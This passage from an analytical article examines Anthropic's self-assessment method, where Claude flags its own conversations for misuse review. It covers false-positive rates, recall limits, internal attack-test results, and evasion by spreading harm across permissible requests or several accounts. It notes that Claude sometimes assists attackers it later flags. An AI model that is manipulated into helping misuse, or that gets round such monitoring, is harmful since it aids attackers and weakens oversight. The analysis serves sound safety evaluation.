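| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

In the middle row, reviewers receive 10,770 of every million conversations, and about 13 in 14 of those are harmless. Reading them all at two minutes each takes about 360 hours. This review also means that Anthropic may keep, and its staff may read, the private conversations of thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

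Self-assessment doesn't block requests because it would interrupt too many users. Anthropic's production classifier for dangerous weapons refuses about 0.05% of traffic, so blocking at a 1% false-positive rate would interrupt users about 20 times as often. A threshold this sensitive can still be useful for finding leads.

Reviewers can start with the conversations that Claude rates as high priority, though this saves less time if many harmless conversations also get a high rating. Reviewers can also group flags by account. If 1% of harmless conversations are flagged, an account with 1,000 of them would have about ten flags, so an account of similar size with 300 flags stands out. False alarms won't be spread evenly, since a crime novelist or a security company will set off more than most people. But grouping still makes sustained misuse much easier to spot than a single harmful conversation.

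### Measuring coverage on real traffic

Once reviewers have confirmed some harmful conversations, the developer can calculate what share of them the real-time classifiers had blocked. A test set written from the classifiers' own rules can't provide this figure. If self-assessment leads reviewers to 780 harmful conversations and the classifiers had blocked 500 of them, their block rate on that set is 64%. The developer can repeat this calculation for each type of harm.

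The figure still leaves out harm that self-assessment missed, and random checks do little to correct this. In the middle row of the table, 220 harmful conversations are among the roughly 989,000 that self-assessment didn't flag. If experts read 2,000 of those at random, they have a 64% chance of finding no harmful ones. In that case, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that self-assessment had missed fewer than about 1,480 harmful conversations, so its recall could be anywhere from 34% to 100%.

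Experts could narrow this range by reading more conversations on topics where harm is plausible, such as virology or network security, and fewer on topics such as recipes. But choosing those topics requires some idea of where the harm might be, and the goal was to find harm that nobody expected.

Anthropic also tested whether self-assessment can recognise types of harm missing from its training data. Prothom Alo reports that researchers removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the data, and that Claude still flagged 90% of these threats. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on having seen each type of misuse labelled. It is weaker evidence about harms that nobody has described yet, because Claude would have read a great deal about fraud and hacking elsewhere in its training. The researchers also had to know about these harms to remove them.

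### What the method has found

Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. For example, according to Prothom Alo, it detected more than 100,000 child sexual abuse cases connected with a single customer in August 2026, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

This result is serious, whatever the method's exact recall. Anthropic already knew that child sexual abuse was a harm to guard against, so if its other safeguards did miss these cases, the more likely causes are low recall in those safeguards or a classifier that wasn't running on that customer's traffic. Self-assessment can therefore also expose failures in areas the developer thought it had covered, including traffic gaps like the one on the contractor platforms, but only if it runs on the affected platform and someone receives its flags.

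Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. A developer can add a confirmed case directly to a classifier's training data if the request was within that classifier's scope. Otherwise, the developer first has to decide whether to widen the scope.

If the developer trains one detector on cases that another found, the two will agree more often, which makes later agreement figures harder to interpret. Part of the increase may be real improvement on those cases, but the detectors may also now share more blind spots. The developer would need a separate set of cases, labelled by people, to tell improvement from shared blind spots.

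### Whether users can influence the assessment

Claude assesses a conversation after reading everything the user wrote, including anything meant to mislead it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A small external classifier may understand less, but O'Shei points out that it is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment relies on the model doubting a false story that it accepted while answering.

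Anthropic accepts that this is a weakness. Business Today reports the company's acknowledgement that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. Prothom Alo gives results from Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests:

| Safeguards in the test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Self-assessment alone | 54% |
| A separate safeguard that blocks in real time | 25% |

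Self-assessment reduced successful attacks by about a third, and the separate safeguard reduced them by about two thirds. Since self-assessment can't block anything by itself, the test presumably counted an attack as failed if Claude flagged it. In practice, a reviewer might not see the flag until after the attacker had finished.

The results support O'Shei's view that self-assessment shouldn't be the only safeguard. They also suggest that Claude sometimes flags attackers it has helped. Attackers can't see the assessments, so they may not learn that Claude flagged them until Anthropic closes their account.

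O'Shei describes Anthropic as using self-assessment instead of sending every exchange to an external filter. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer, and according to Business Today, Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards to prevent harm. This division of work makes sense because self-assessment has broad coverage and is probably best at finding people who don't hide what they are doing, while a separate classifier covers less but is harder to manipulate.

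### Harm spread over permissible requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that people can get harmful results by combining answers that are each permissible.

It's hard to say whether this is a failure of coverage or of robustness. The first section suggested testing unclear cases by asking for the same content without the cover story. The classifier blocks a plain request for the harmful result, which makes this look like a failure of robustness. But when the evaluator repeats the user's actual requests, the classifier allows every one, which looks like a failure of coverage. None of these requests has a cover story to remove, though, and the developer wants to allow each of them. Adding them to the scope would mean refusing the same help to everyone with an ordinary reason to ask.

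The formula 1 − *cr* has the same problem because it counts single requests. If every request in the project is harmless when judged alone, a classifier can block every harmful request with no false positives and still do nothing to stop the project.

The distinction between coverage and robustness works better if the developer defines the scope in terms of everything a user does over time. Coverage is then how often a safeguard recognises a harmful pattern when the user doesn't try to hide it. Robustness is how often it recognises the pattern when the user does try to hide it, for example by using several accounts. Both become harder to test, because an evaluator needs realistic histories of harmful and harmless users instead of a list of questions.

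Brown and colleagues recommend "stateful defences", which record a user's past requests and answers and judge them together. Self-assessment does this within one conversation, because Claude assesses everything up to its latest answer. To detect harm spread over several conversations, the developer also has to link those conversations.

Researchers are starting to compare these approaches. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes a monitor that reads one assistant message at a time and others that read the whole transcript so far. Under one set of instructions, the monitor judges what the assistant did, not how malicious the user's requests were. This matters when the requests look innocent, and it avoids blaming an assistant for malicious requests it refused.

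Connecting conversations means keeping them, which some businesses don't allow. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers. As described by Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, the system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, explains what happens when it detects something suspicious. It creates a file listing the type of harm and the transcripts concerned, the customer's security team reads them, and the team reports back to Anthropic. (Anthropic calls the file a "Safety Case", but it has nothing to do with the structured arguments that Clymer and colleagues propose.)

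Anthropic receives information about the alert but can't read the prompts or answers. This should work well when an employee or an intruder is misusing a customer's account, since the customer wants to know. It works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the customer then decides what to tell Anthropic about its own transcripts.
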